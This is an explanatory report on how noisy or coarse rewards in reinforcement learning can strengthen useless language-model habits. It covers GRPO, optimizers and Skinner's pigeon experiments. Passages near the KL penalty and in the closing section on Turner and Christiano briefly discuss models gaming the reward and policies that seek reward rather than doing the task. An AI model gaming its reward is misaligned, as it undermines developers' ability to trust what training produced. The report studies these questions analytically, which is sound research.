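# Accidental (superstitious) reinforcement from noisy rewards in reinforcement learning

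## How reinforcement learning turns rewards into behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system acts, something scores the outcome, and a training algorithm makes whatever came before a good score more likely to happen again. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists applications ranging from arcade games and car driving to the navigation of stratospheric balloons. Developers later applied the method to language models. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), they first used it, from about 2022, to fit a model's answers to human preferences, and then, with automatic checking of final answers, to improve its mathematics and programming.

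Suppose a language model being trained on arithmetic problems opens a response with "Let me look at this with fresh eyes", which contributes nothing, and then gets the sum right. A checking program compares the final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the whole response more probable, including the opening phrase. On the next problem, the model is slightly more likely to begin the same way. Strengthening a behaviour that came before a reward but did not help to cause it is called accidental reinforcement. The psychologist B. F. Skinner described something similar in pigeons and called it superstition.

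One such accident has a tiny effect, and the next response that contains the phrase may well be wrong, in which case the adjustment goes the other way. Whether these adjustments cancel out depends on how the algorithm calculates them.

### Policies, returns and credit

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the rule is usually a neural network, and learning changes the network's weights. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its only immediate effect is to add that token to the end of the text. A response of a thousand tokens is therefore a thousand actions, though a reader would naturally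 think of it as one.

The return is the total reward that follows an action, or that a whole attempt earns. Many reinforcement learning problems discount later rewards, so that they count for less than early ones. Language-model training normally applies no discount, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the arithmetic case, the only reward comes at the end, so without a discount every token in the response has the same return.

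The remaining problem is credit assignment, which means deciding which earlier actions or computations a reward should strengthen. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a single success can depend on a vast number of internal decisions. Zhang defines an action's contribution as the difference between two expected rewards, both measured from the situation just before the action. One is the expected reward if the model takes the action it actually took, and the other is the expected reward if it takes an alternative, with everything afterwards following the same rules. For the fresh-eyes phrase, the difference is zero or close to it. Ordinary training does not make this comparison for each action and works only from the responses and their scores.

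### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they turned out. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic form under the name REINFORCE. In current notation the update after one action is

Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, a for the action the model sampled in situation s, and π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave that action. The gradient of the log-probability, written with ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make the action more probable. G is the return. The baseline, b, is a reference value such as an average of recent returns, and the return minus the baseline is the advantage. The step size α is a positive number that sets how far one update goes. In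 words: if the action turned out better than the reference value, make it more likely; if it turned out worse, make it less likely; and the bigger the difference, the bigger the change. The formula contains no term for why the return was high.

For a single yes-or-no choice, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Williams works out the case where one weight, w, controls the probability p of saying yes through the S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient is then 1 − p if the choice was yes and −p if it was no. In this example, "yes" means writing the phrase, which the model does 10% of the time. Its answers are right half the time, whether or not it writes the phrase. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 1, which is unrealistically large but keeps the numbers simple.

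| Phrase | Answer | How often | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| written | right | 5% | +0.45 |
| written | wrong | 5% | −0.45 |
| left out | right | 45% | −0.05 |
| left out | wrong | 45% | +0.05 |

One lucky use of the phrase raises its probability from 10% to about 15%, and one unlucky use lowers it to about 7%. When each change is weighted by how often it happens, the four rows sum to zero. This follows from a theorem Williams proved, which states that if every weight has the same step size, the average update equals the step size times the gradient of expected reward. On average, the updates therefore neither favour nor discourage a phrase that has no effect on expected reward, however large the individual updates are.

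The theorem holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action the model sampled, but the choice of baseline affects how much the updates vary. With b set to zero in the example, wrong answers cause no change, while a right answer with the phrase moves w by 0.9 instead of 0.45. The average change is still zero, but the mean squared change is twice as large. Lambert explains that baselines are used because they reduce the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. A good baseline therefore reduces the size of accidental updates but does not eliminate them.

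### How GRPO scores a response

Much current training of language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls the "workhorse" for improving their reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict returns. GRPO takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model writes a group of responses (64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*), a reward model or checking program scores each one, and the advantage of response i is

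Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has eight responses and rewards are 0 or 1. If four responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about +2.65, and the seven wrong ones have about −0.38 each. A lucky guess on a problem the model nearly always fails is therefore reinforced more than two and a half times as strongly as a right answer on a problem it solves half the time, and so is any pointless phrase in the guess. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the prompt provides no learning signal.

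GRPO compares each response's reward with a group mean that includes that reward. This is harmless, although it appears to break the condition on baselines. According to the formulas Lambert gives for a close relative of GRPO, including the response's own reward only shrinks its distance from the baseline by a constant fraction, which is one eighth in a group of eight.

GRPO then gives every token in the response the same advantage, a practice called whole-response credit in this report. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states this as a formal remark, noting that a token's advantage does not depend on its position. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, instead uses a learned value network to give each token its own estimate. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. In that version, a token's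 advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from the steps that end at or after it.

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over actions. It is high when the model might write many different things and close to zero when it writes nearly the same thing every time. The KL penalty is a training term that penalizes a model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Clay and colleagues describe its purpose as keeping the language fluent and discouraging the model from gaming the reward. It also discourages accidental habits, because they too are departures from the reference. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. Many later implementations set the weight to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, and Lambert reports the same trend in training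 for reasoning.

### Noise, coarse credit and wrong rewards

Accidental reinforcement has two sources. The fresh-eyes case mixes them, and simpler cases pull them apart.

Noise means that the same action gets different returns by luck, even when a learner makes only a single choice. Suppose a learner chooses between two buttons, each of which gives a reward of 1 half the time. If it presses the left button and gets the reward, the update raises the probability of pressing left, although left is no better than right. In a language model, much of the luck comes from sampling. The model picks tokens partly at random, so the same opening can lead to a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A model can also guess correctly, and a grader can make mistakes. Lambert adds that trainers often estimate returns from a small set of attempts, and that rewards of only 0 or 1 vary more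 than closely clustered scores would.

In the extreme case, the reward is a coin toss unrelated to the response. Chen and colleagues prove that GRPO advantages are then symmetric around zero, so upward and downward updates balance on average. But the advantages within a single group are seldom all zero. With eight responses and a fair coin, all eight rewards are the same in only 1 of 128 groups on average. In every other group, GRPO strengthens some responses and weakens others by chance.

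Coarse credit assignment, in which many actions share one return, can reinforce irrelevant actions even when the reward is not random. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate credit with a small maze in which the reward is fixed and the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches it. A learner that gives the full return to every move will still strengthen the later moves of a successful run along with the first. Williams wrote that his method for multi-step tasks works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and found it especially slow. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in early uses of the method on language models, where every token received the same signal regardless of its contribution, so the gradient estimates had high variance.

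The two sources can look alike at the level of a single token, because under coarse credit the token's return varies with everything else in the response, but they need different remedies. Dividing credit more finely would not help the learner with two buttons, who has only one action to credit, and a perfectly reliable reward would not help with the later moves in the maze.

A systematic error in the reward, which consistently favours the wrong behaviour, has a different effect from random noise. Suppose a flawed grader passes 60% of responses that contain the phrase but only 50% of those that do not. The phrase now helps to cause the reward. In the worked example, the average change in w rises from zero to +0.009 per response. It stays positive as long as the flaw remains, so further training entrenches the phrase. The update is still working as Williams's theorem describes.

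Habits caused by chance rewards can be hard to distinguish from those caused by a flawed grader by looking at the finished model. For example, a model that starts every response with the same phrase may have learned to do so in either way. One check is to compare the rewards of responses with and without the phrase. Another is to repeat the training, since only a habit caused by the grader should appear each time. However, Clay and colleagues note that responses a model already favours come up more often in training and so receive more chance rewards. Several runs from the same starting model might therefore produce similar accidental habits.

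The theorem does not settle whether such accidents leave lasting habits or average out with more training. If a phrase is useless, the expected change in its probability is zero, but that is an average over many possible updates from the same weights. Training takes only one of those updates, and the model then samples its next responses from the altered policy. If chance raises a phrase's probability from 10% to 15%, the phrase appears 50% more often, and later chance changes start from 15%. Williams listed as a major limitation that the analysis gives the average direction of the next step but does not by itself predict where the learner ends up.

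## Skinner's pigeons and the experiments that followed

When a chance reward makes a behaviour more frequent, the next reward is more likely to arrive during that behaviour. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner proposed that this feedback alone could produce a ritual. Later researchers who recorded pigeons in more detail mostly concluded that he had misinterpreted the birds' behaviour, although some evidence still supports him.

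### Food on a timer

Skinner kept his pigeons hungry, at 75% of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, regardless of what the bird did. The interval was 15 seconds in most of the cases he describes.

Six of the eight birds developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One bird made two or three counter-clockwise turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had seen little of these movements before the feedings began.

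Skinner thought the process was obvious. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the hopper appeared. If food returns before that tendency fades, the bird will probably be making the same movement, and the food will strengthen it further. Skinner held that closeness in time was enough, writing that to call a reward contingent on a response "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response".

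On this account, a habit forms more easily when the interval between feedings is short. Two seconds after eating, most pigeons are still near the hopper and doing much the same thing, but after ten seconds they are doing different things in different parts of the cage, so food is less likely to arrive during the same movement again. A long interval also leaves time for unrewarded repetitions, which weaken the habit. Skinner reported that 15 seconds worked very well and a minute much less well. In one case, though, once a habit had formed, he could extend the interval to two minutes without any sign of the habit weakening.

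Skinner followed one bird for many hours, feeding it once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left. This grew more energetic until the whole body turned too, and eventually it became mainly a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the feeding, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping came back when he resumed the feeding. He then extinguished it a second time and resumed the feeding again, but the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never returned. Skinner's account can easily explain this change, because a new series of coincidences could strengthen a new movement.

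However, the 10,000 hops come from a single bird. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner did not report how many sessions he ran, how close in time each movement came to food, or how the rates of the different movements changed. Without those figures, readers cannot check whether the movements that became more frequent were the ones that food had happened to follow. Skinner also conceded that the fixed schedule favored some movements over others. Pigeons go through a fairly uniform sequence of movements after eating, so food that arrives every 15 seconds tends to follow the same few.

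### What the birds did between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with an observer who watched each interval from start to finish and pressed a button for each of 16 kinds of behaviour. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. The records showed how likely each behaviour was in each second after a feeding.

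The behaviour settled into two kinds. Interim activities, such as turning, flapping the wings or moving along the wall, filled the early part of the interval, when food never came, and differed somewhat from bird to bird. A terminal response then took over and usually lasted until the hopper appeared. In all four birds, the terminal response became pecking at the wall with the food opening. Two other pigeons, which had to peck a key to be fed, divided their time in much the same way. Accidental reinforcement could not easily explain the interim activities, since they rarely coincided with food. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of the habits Skinner described were interim activities, because these were often the more striking behaviour early in training.

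The way pecking arose is even harder to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food followed this behaviour more often than any other, so by Skinner's reasoning it should have grown stronger. Instead, it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session. Once a bird started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response, even over as many as 140 further sessions.

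Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the time since the last feeding had become a signal for food, as a bell was for Pavlov's dogs. Food makes pigeons peck, so a signal for food comes to make them peck too. The researchers did not think this explained every case. In their scheme, the animal's situation and evolutionary history produce a set of behaviours, and reward still selects among them.

In 1985, Timberlake and Lucas reported nine experiments in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, most of which delivered food every 15 seconds. Their birds also behaved alike, but hardly any of them pecked. A typical bird circled away from the hopper after eating, then came back and stepped from side to side along the wall, bumping it with its breast, bobbing its head and swinging its neck. Several of the habits Skinner had described as different were parts of this one routine. Four of the experiments,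 with four birds in each, tested Skinner's explanation directly.

| What Timberlake and Lucas did | What accidental reinforcement predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn, then gave free food | The trained movement persists, because it often comes just before food | The trained movement faded and the usual wall routine replaced it |
| Stopped food for 12 sessions, then restarted it | A new movement may take over | The usual wall routine returned |
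| Gave food for staying near the hopper wall | Time at the wall rises sharply | No consistent rise |
| Withheld food if the bird was near the hopper wall | The wall routine fails to develop | All four developed it; one kept it up, one soon gave it up and two did less of it over time |

The first row is the most informative, because training gave the chosen movement the kind of head start that Skinner's feedback needs. The observer did not know which birds had learned which movement. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food triggers an existing set of food-seeking behaviours, and that the surroundings shape their form. When they moved the hopper from the wall to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when looking for scattered grain.

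Timberlake and Lucas did not claim that reward had no effect. Birds that had first learned to turn moved around more afterwards, and individuals had recognizable styles, with some scratching at the wall more and others swinging their necks more. A defender of Skinner could say that food calls up the routine and accidental pairings then maintain it, but Timberlake and Lucas replied that birds should then start out alike and grow apart as each experiences different pairings. Their impression was that behaviour instead varied more at first and then settled into the common pattern, though they had not measured this precisely.

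In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) extended the work to male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. They found no habits peculiar to individual birds in any group. According to *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022), the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor. The food-seeking explanation predicts this pattern of differences between species and similarity within each one. However, Timberlake and Fernandez worked on much of this evidence, so the later studies are not fully independent of one another.

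### Habits that first earned food

The best evidence for Skinner's view comes from a different procedure, in which a response produces food for a while and food then arrives regardless of what the animal does. Allen Neuringer reported in 1970 that pigeons given food for their first three pecks at a key went on pecking when the food no longer depended on it. Each peck had also produced a flash of light, which might itself have become rewarding, but the pecking persisted in a 1989 replication that removed the flash.

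The replication also measured the timing, and food seldom if ever arrived at the exact moment of a peck. If accidental reinforcement kept the birds pecking, it must have worked across short delays, so any explanation based on closeness in time has to specify how short the delay must be.

A light that goes with food can also make pigeons peck without any chance pairing of pecks and food, which offers a rival explanation for the pecking. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up just before food came, whether or not the bird pecked it. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Others later showed that pigeons peck such a key even when pecking cancels the food. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that Neuringer's study and others like it did not rule out this explanation. They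 add that in many such experiments pecking declined once food became free, often almost to nothing. The two birds that Timberlake and Lucas had trained to peck the wall, where there was no lit key, also stopped pecking.

Clinical practice offers a test of accidental reinforcement outside the laboratory. Therapists sometimes give attention, food or breaks on a timer to people who injure themselves or behave disruptively, so that these rewards no longer depend on the behaviour. Some rewards must still come just after an outburst, and if closeness in time were enough to reinforce behaviour, they should often keep the outbursts going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez, however, cite a meta-analysis that found large reductions in problem behaviour, and they report that accidental reinforcement appears to be rare in this work. In the reported cases, the effect reversed quickly when therapists withheld a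 scheduled reward for a few seconds after an outburst. But most of these studies tracked only a few behaviours, so free rewards could have strengthened others that researchers did not record.

### Whether pigeons can tell what they caused

Skinner's explanation could suggest that pigeons cannot tell food they have earned from food that simply arrives. Peter Killeen tested a similar distinction in 1978. A pigeon pecked at a lit key, which went dark sometimes because of a peck and sometimes by itself. Two side keys then lit up. The bird earned food by pecking the right-hand key if it had caused the change, or the left-hand key if it had not.

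*Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?* (Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe, 2023) describes Killeen's results and reports a repeat of the experiment with six pigeons. Killeen's birds answered correctly on 80–90% of trials. They were more likely to answer "I did it" when their last peck was recent, and they favoured whichever answer earned more food. Killeen concluded that pigeons can detect causes quite well and that superstition comes from bias. An animal will act more often as though it caused something if doing so brings more reward, even when it can tell whether it did.

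The new birds were also fairly accurate when the event was a light going off. When the event was a delivery of food, accuracy fell almost to chance and stayed low after extra training. This matters for Skinner's experiment because his birds received food. Eating may disrupt the memory of what came before, or it may turn the bird away from the keys. Even so, the pigeons showed no general tendency to answer "I did it". Their only bias was towards the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for. Poor detection seems to make pigeons uncertain about what they caused, but it doesn't seem to make them assume they caused it.

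### Rituals in people and imagined order in monkeys

In 1987, Koichi Ono gave 20 students three levers and a counter. Points arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, or at varying times with those averages, whatever the students did. Each point came with a red lamp and a short buzz, and nobody told the students to do anything in particular, according to the abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club. The free points produced lasting superstitions in only three of the 20 students, one of whom developed a pattern of lever-pulling.

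Chance rewards can guide behaviour even when no ritual develops. In *The formation of superstitions in an uncontrollable environment*, participants searched for key-press patterns that would earn a reward, although their key presses did not affect the outcomes. They tended to repeat a pattern after a win and change it after a loss. When rewards were frequent, they converged on a few patterns. Unlike Ono's students, these participants were looking for a rule. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that people can invent a rule after one coincidence and then follow it. Human superstition may therefore come more from reasoning than from rewards automatically strengthening behaviour.

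Monkeys can also respond to random rewards with something more elaborate than a repeated movement. In *Superstitious learning of abstract order from random reinforcement*, Jin, Jensen and colleagues (2022) showed three rhesus monkeys pairs of pictures and rewarded some choices with drops of water. Five of the pictures in each session had a hidden ranking, and choosing the higher-ranked picture in a pair always earned a reward. Another five had no ranking, and rewards for choosing them were random. The monkeys trained on four pairs from each set and were then tested on all ten possible pairs in each.

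The monkeys learned the real ranking and also treated the unranked pictures as if they were ranked. Their preferences were consistent and carried over to pairs they had not seen. Jin and colleagues then changed the rule so that having a preference reduced the monkey's rewards. A picture was now rewarded 30% of the time if the monkey had just chosen it, 51% if the monkey had passed it over once since choosing it, and about 66% if the monkey had passed it over twice. The monkeys still formed an order, though a weaker one, and for two of the three it carried over to new pairs.

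Jin and colleagues ran the same task on a simple learning program, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each picture brings and tends to choose the one with the higher estimate. They measured how steep each learner's apparent ranking was, on a scale where random choices score about 0.17. When preferences did not reduce the reward, the monkeys scored about 0.74 and the program 0.73. When preferences did reduce it, the monkeys scored about 0.40 and the program only 0.12.

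When ranking the pictures did not reduce the monkeys' rewards, lucky rewards alone can produce a stable ranking about as strong as the one they showed. Lucky rewards cannot explain the rankings that formed when ranking did reduce rewards. Jin and colleagues suggest that the monkeys assumed an order there because they had seen so many ordered sets. All three had practised ranking tasks before, for between a month and several years, and ranked and unranked pairs alternated unpredictably. The monkeys may also have liked some pictures more than others. *Superstitious Ordering Despite Discouragement*, a follow-up with human participants, reports the same pattern in its abstract for geometric shapes and natural images. People formed orderings even though the rewards discouraged them, and a similar learning program again did not match their choices.

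### What carries over to machine learning

Skinner's principle describes a policy-gradient update better than it describes his pigeons. The update does not depend on what caused the reward, whereas food triggers built-in feeding behavior in a hungry pigeon. In ordinary training, a language model does not read the reward as part of its prompt, so the reward cannot trigger a built-in routine in the same way.

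Staddon and Simmelhag argued that reward selects among behaviours an animal already produces. Likewise, reinforcement learning can only credit a policy for actions it samples. Random rewards can amplify what a language model already tends to do. The model gets these tendencies from training on text, much as pigeons got theirs from evolution.

In the pigeon dispute, similar behavior across birds was evidence against accidental reinforcement, because independent accidents should have produced different habits. Similar habits across training runs are weaker evidence against it when the runs start from the same language model, because they share that model's tendencies.

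Timing also works differently. In Skinner's account, a movement is reinforced because it comes just before the food. When credit goes to the whole response, a useless opening phrase gets as much credit a thousand tokens before the answer as it would right next to it.

The analogy is weakest on the feeding schedule. A timer fed Skinner's birds at the end of every interval. If GRPO scored each interval as one attempt, the rewards would all be identical, so there would be no learning signal and no habit would form. The learning signal is also missing when rewards stop. Skinner's bird gave up hopping after thousands of unrewarded hops, but a group of responses that all score zero doesn't train the model to use a useless phrase less often.

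Psychologists had to infer from a bird's movements what each feeding had strengthened, whereas researchers can calculate how much a lucky reward changes each weight in a neural network, because the update rule is explicit.

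## What a lucky reward strengthens inside a network

Suppose a language model opens half its responses with "Let me look at this with fresh eyes", and a coin toss decides each reward, so the phrase cannot affect the reward. As in the earlier worked example, a single weight sets the phrase's probability p through the logistic curve. The curve's input is called the logit, and a logit of zero gives p = 0.5. The baseline is 0.5 and the step size is 0.1.

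If the model writes the phrase and the coin flip gives a reward of 1, the advantage and the gradient are both 0.5, so the logit rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and p goes from 0.5 to about 0.506. If the reward is 0, the logit falls by the same amount and p drops to about 0.494. When the model leaves the phrase out, the signs reverse, and the average change is again zero.

### Why the average is zero

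Williams's theorem guarantees the same balance for any p. The reason is that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero when each action counts as often as the policy picks it:

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The sums are over all actions available in situation s. The first step follows because the gradient of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's gradient divided by the quantity. The last step follows because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

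If the reward is independent of the action, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[(G − b) ∇ log π] = E[G − b] × E[∇ log π] = E[G − b] × 0 = 0

The updates cancel on average even if the average advantage is not zero. If the coin paid out 90% of the time and the baseline stayed at 0.5, most responses with the phrase would strengthen it, but most responses without it would weaken it by just as much. The proof covers every weight in the network.

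OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on deep reinforcement learning, uses the same fact to prove that rewards received before an action do not, on average, push its probability up or down. The proof does not automatically extend to later rewards, because a later event can reveal which action was taken. In OpenAI's example, a person chooses each morning between a jog and going to work early, with even odds, so anyone who learns that the person went to work early also knows that there was no jog. The average push from a later reward is therefore zero only if the action does not affect that reward.

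Noise makes the updates vary but doesn't push them in a consistent direction. This variation can easily hide a real effect. Suppose the trainer averages the updates from 100 responses before changing the weight. A useless phrase then becomes more likely after about 46% of batches, less likely after another 46%, and doesn't change after the rest. If the phrase instead raises the chance of a reward from 50% to 60%, the average update is 0.0025, which is about the same size as the typical random error in a batch of 100. The phrase still becomes less likely after about 13% of batches.

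In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski describes pushes in the wrong direction as noise that "should eventually cancel out", but adds that this seems to require the learner to face the same situation repeatedly. Even then, the proof applies only to the next update.

The baseline affects which outcomes strengthen a behaviour. With a baseline of −1 in the coin-toss example, the advantage is positive even when there is no reward. Using the phrase now raises the logit by 0.05 without a reward and by 0.1 with one, while leaving the phrase out lowers it by the same amounts. The average change is still zero, but every update makes the model more likely to repeat its last choice, however good or bad that choice was. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour in *Beyond variance reduction*.

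### From the action to the weights

A real network computes the logit through a long calculation involving many weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works backwards through this calculation to find how much a small change in each weight would change the output. A toy network with three internal units shows how this applies to a lucky reward.

Each unit receives an input of 1 through an incoming weight of 1, so all three are equally active. Unit A connects to the phrase's logit with a weight of +1, unit B connects with a weight of −1, and unit C has no connection to it. The logit is 1 − 1 = 0, so p is again 0.5. The model writes the phrase, the coin flip gives a reward of 1, and the trainer applies the same update as before to every weight.

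| Unit | Effect on the phrase | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | makes it more likely | 1 → 1.025 | 1 → 1.025 |
| B | makes it less likely | 1 → 0.975 | −1 → −0.975 |
| C | none | 1 → 1 | no connection |

The logit rises to 0.1 and p to about 0.525, a bigger jump than before because four weights moved instead of one.

The update strengthens the phrase, although the phrase did not cause the reward. All three units were active when the reward arrived, but the update affects them differently. It strengthens unit A, which helped produce the phrase, weakens unit B, which made the phrase less likely, and leaves unit C unchanged.

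Credit therefore passes through two steps, and the accident happens in the first. The algorithm first links the reward to the action statistically, based only on the fact that the phrase appeared and a reward followed. It then uses calculus to trace how the network's weights produced the phrase. Better calculus would not prevent the accident, because the computations it traces really did produce the phrase.

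Some older learning systems made mistakes in the second step too. Demski describes the classifier systems that John Holland began developing in the 1970s, in which a rule that led to a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. "Parasites" could accumulate money by activating useful rules without really contributing anything. Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of this scheme. Backpropagation gives no credit to a rule for activating something already fully on, because a small change to that rule would not change the output.

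### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient measures local sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if a weight changed slightly. A computation's causal contribution is the difference it made to what happened, which one could test by removing the computation and rerunning the network. Large gradients and large causal contributions often occur together, but not always.

Suppose the toy network has a fourth unit, D, which is as active as the others and connects to the logit through a trainable weight that happens to be zero. D contributed nothing to the phrase, since removing it would change nothing. But a small increase in its outgoing weight would make the phrase more likely, so the lucky reward raises that weight from 0 to 0.025, the same increase as unit A's weight receives. If D responds to triangles in the prompt, the model is now slightly more likely to use the phrase in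 geometry problems.

The computations fully responsible for the phrase can also get almost no credit for it, because a phrase the model nearly always writes can hardly become more likely. If the model writes it 99% of the time, the gradient is only 0.01, and a lucky use raises the logit by 0.0005, a fiftieth of the earlier change.

### How optimizers change the result

The proof applies to the plain update, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size. Most language-model training instead uses the Adam optimizer or its variant AdamW. Adam replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones, called momentum. It also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so every weight has its own adaptive step size.

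Momentum spreads the effect of one lucky reward over many steps. At the usual setting of 0.9, and ignoring the adaptive step size, a lucky use of the phrase moves the logit by 0.0025 immediately and by a little less on each later step, for a total of 0.025. Over a long run, lucky and unlucky rewards still balance on average. But just after a lucky reward, the next step favours the phrase on average, because the leftover momentum pushes in that direction regardless of the next coin flip.

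Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured how closely the stored average of past gradients aligns with the newest gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. The alignment was 0.997 when a language model learned from example texts and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to the policy changing as it learns, which makes old gradients outdated. Gradients that consist mostly of noise would also give a value near zero.

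Adaptive step sizes can do more damage, because they can shrink large gradients more than small ones. In the extreme case, where Adam has no memory of earlier gradients, it uses only the sign of the current gradient, so every step is the same size. Suppose a model writes the useless phrase in 10% of its responses and answers correctly 80% of the time either way, with a baseline of 0.8. The gradient pushes the phrase's probability up after 26% of responses and down after 74%. The plain update balances out because the upward steps are larger on average, but with equal steps the phrase steadily declines. If the model were right only 20% of the time, with a baseline of 0.2, the percentages would swap and the phrase would steadily spread. At 50% accuracy, with a baseline of 0.5, equal steps would still balance.

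Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, constructed a case in which this kind of distortion makes Adam fail. A weight that must stay between −1 and 1 gets one large push in the right direction for every two small pushes in the wrong one. The large push outweighs the two small ones combined, so the plain update finds the best value. With a short memory, Adam shrinks the large push to nearly the size of a small one, so the two small pushes outweigh it and the weight ends up at the worst value in the range. They also proved that for any fixed memory settings in the usual range, there is a problem on which Adam fails.

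Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that in practice people choose Adam's settings after they know the problem. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam converges if its memory of gradient sizes is long enough, and that larger batches reduce the memory required. With a long memory, the number Adam divides by hardly depends on the current gradient, so Adam acts almost as if its step size were fixed, and opposite pushes can cancel again. The risk of a false direction is therefore greatest with short memories and small batches.

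Adaptive step sizes can also spread accidental reinforcement more widely through the network. Because Adam divides by the typical size of a weight's gradients, a weight that barely affects the sampled text can move about as far as one that affects it strongly. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, AdamW changed about 9% of the weights, while the plain update changed about 0.01% and reached similar scores. They attribute part of this difference to adaptive step sizes. Unit C would still get no credit under Adam because its gradient is exactly zero, but a computation that only slightly influenced the phrase could get substantial credit.

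Clipping can upset the balance in another way. GRPO and PPO limit how far training on one batch can shift a token's probability, often to 20% above or below its value when the model sampled it. Once a rewarded token reaches the upper limit, that response stops pushing its probability up. A token with a probability of 50% can gain ten percentage points before this happens, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2 points, so rare tokens hit the limit much sooner, as Chen and colleagues note. If clipping removes some upward pushes without removing equal downward ones, the pushes may not average to zero, even when rewards are assigned by coin toss.

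However, Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training and never affected more than 0.2% in their runs with one mathematics model. For that model, they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Researchers disagree about how much that correction matters when rewards are random.

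### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a trained agent will probably not make reward its main goal, and that reward is better understood as a signal that updates the agent's internal computations. In one example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the AI is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens its routines for recognizing and picking up rubbish. It does not automatically make the AI want the button to be pressed.

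In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded would tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, so training should favour it over time. Turner answers a similar point in the essay by noting that selection for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as getting reward.

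Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but added a correction in November 2022 saying that this is "not true in general" for policy-gradient methods. The revised essay says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The toy network shows why the original wording was too broad, since unit C was active before the reward but gained no strength, and unit B lost strength.

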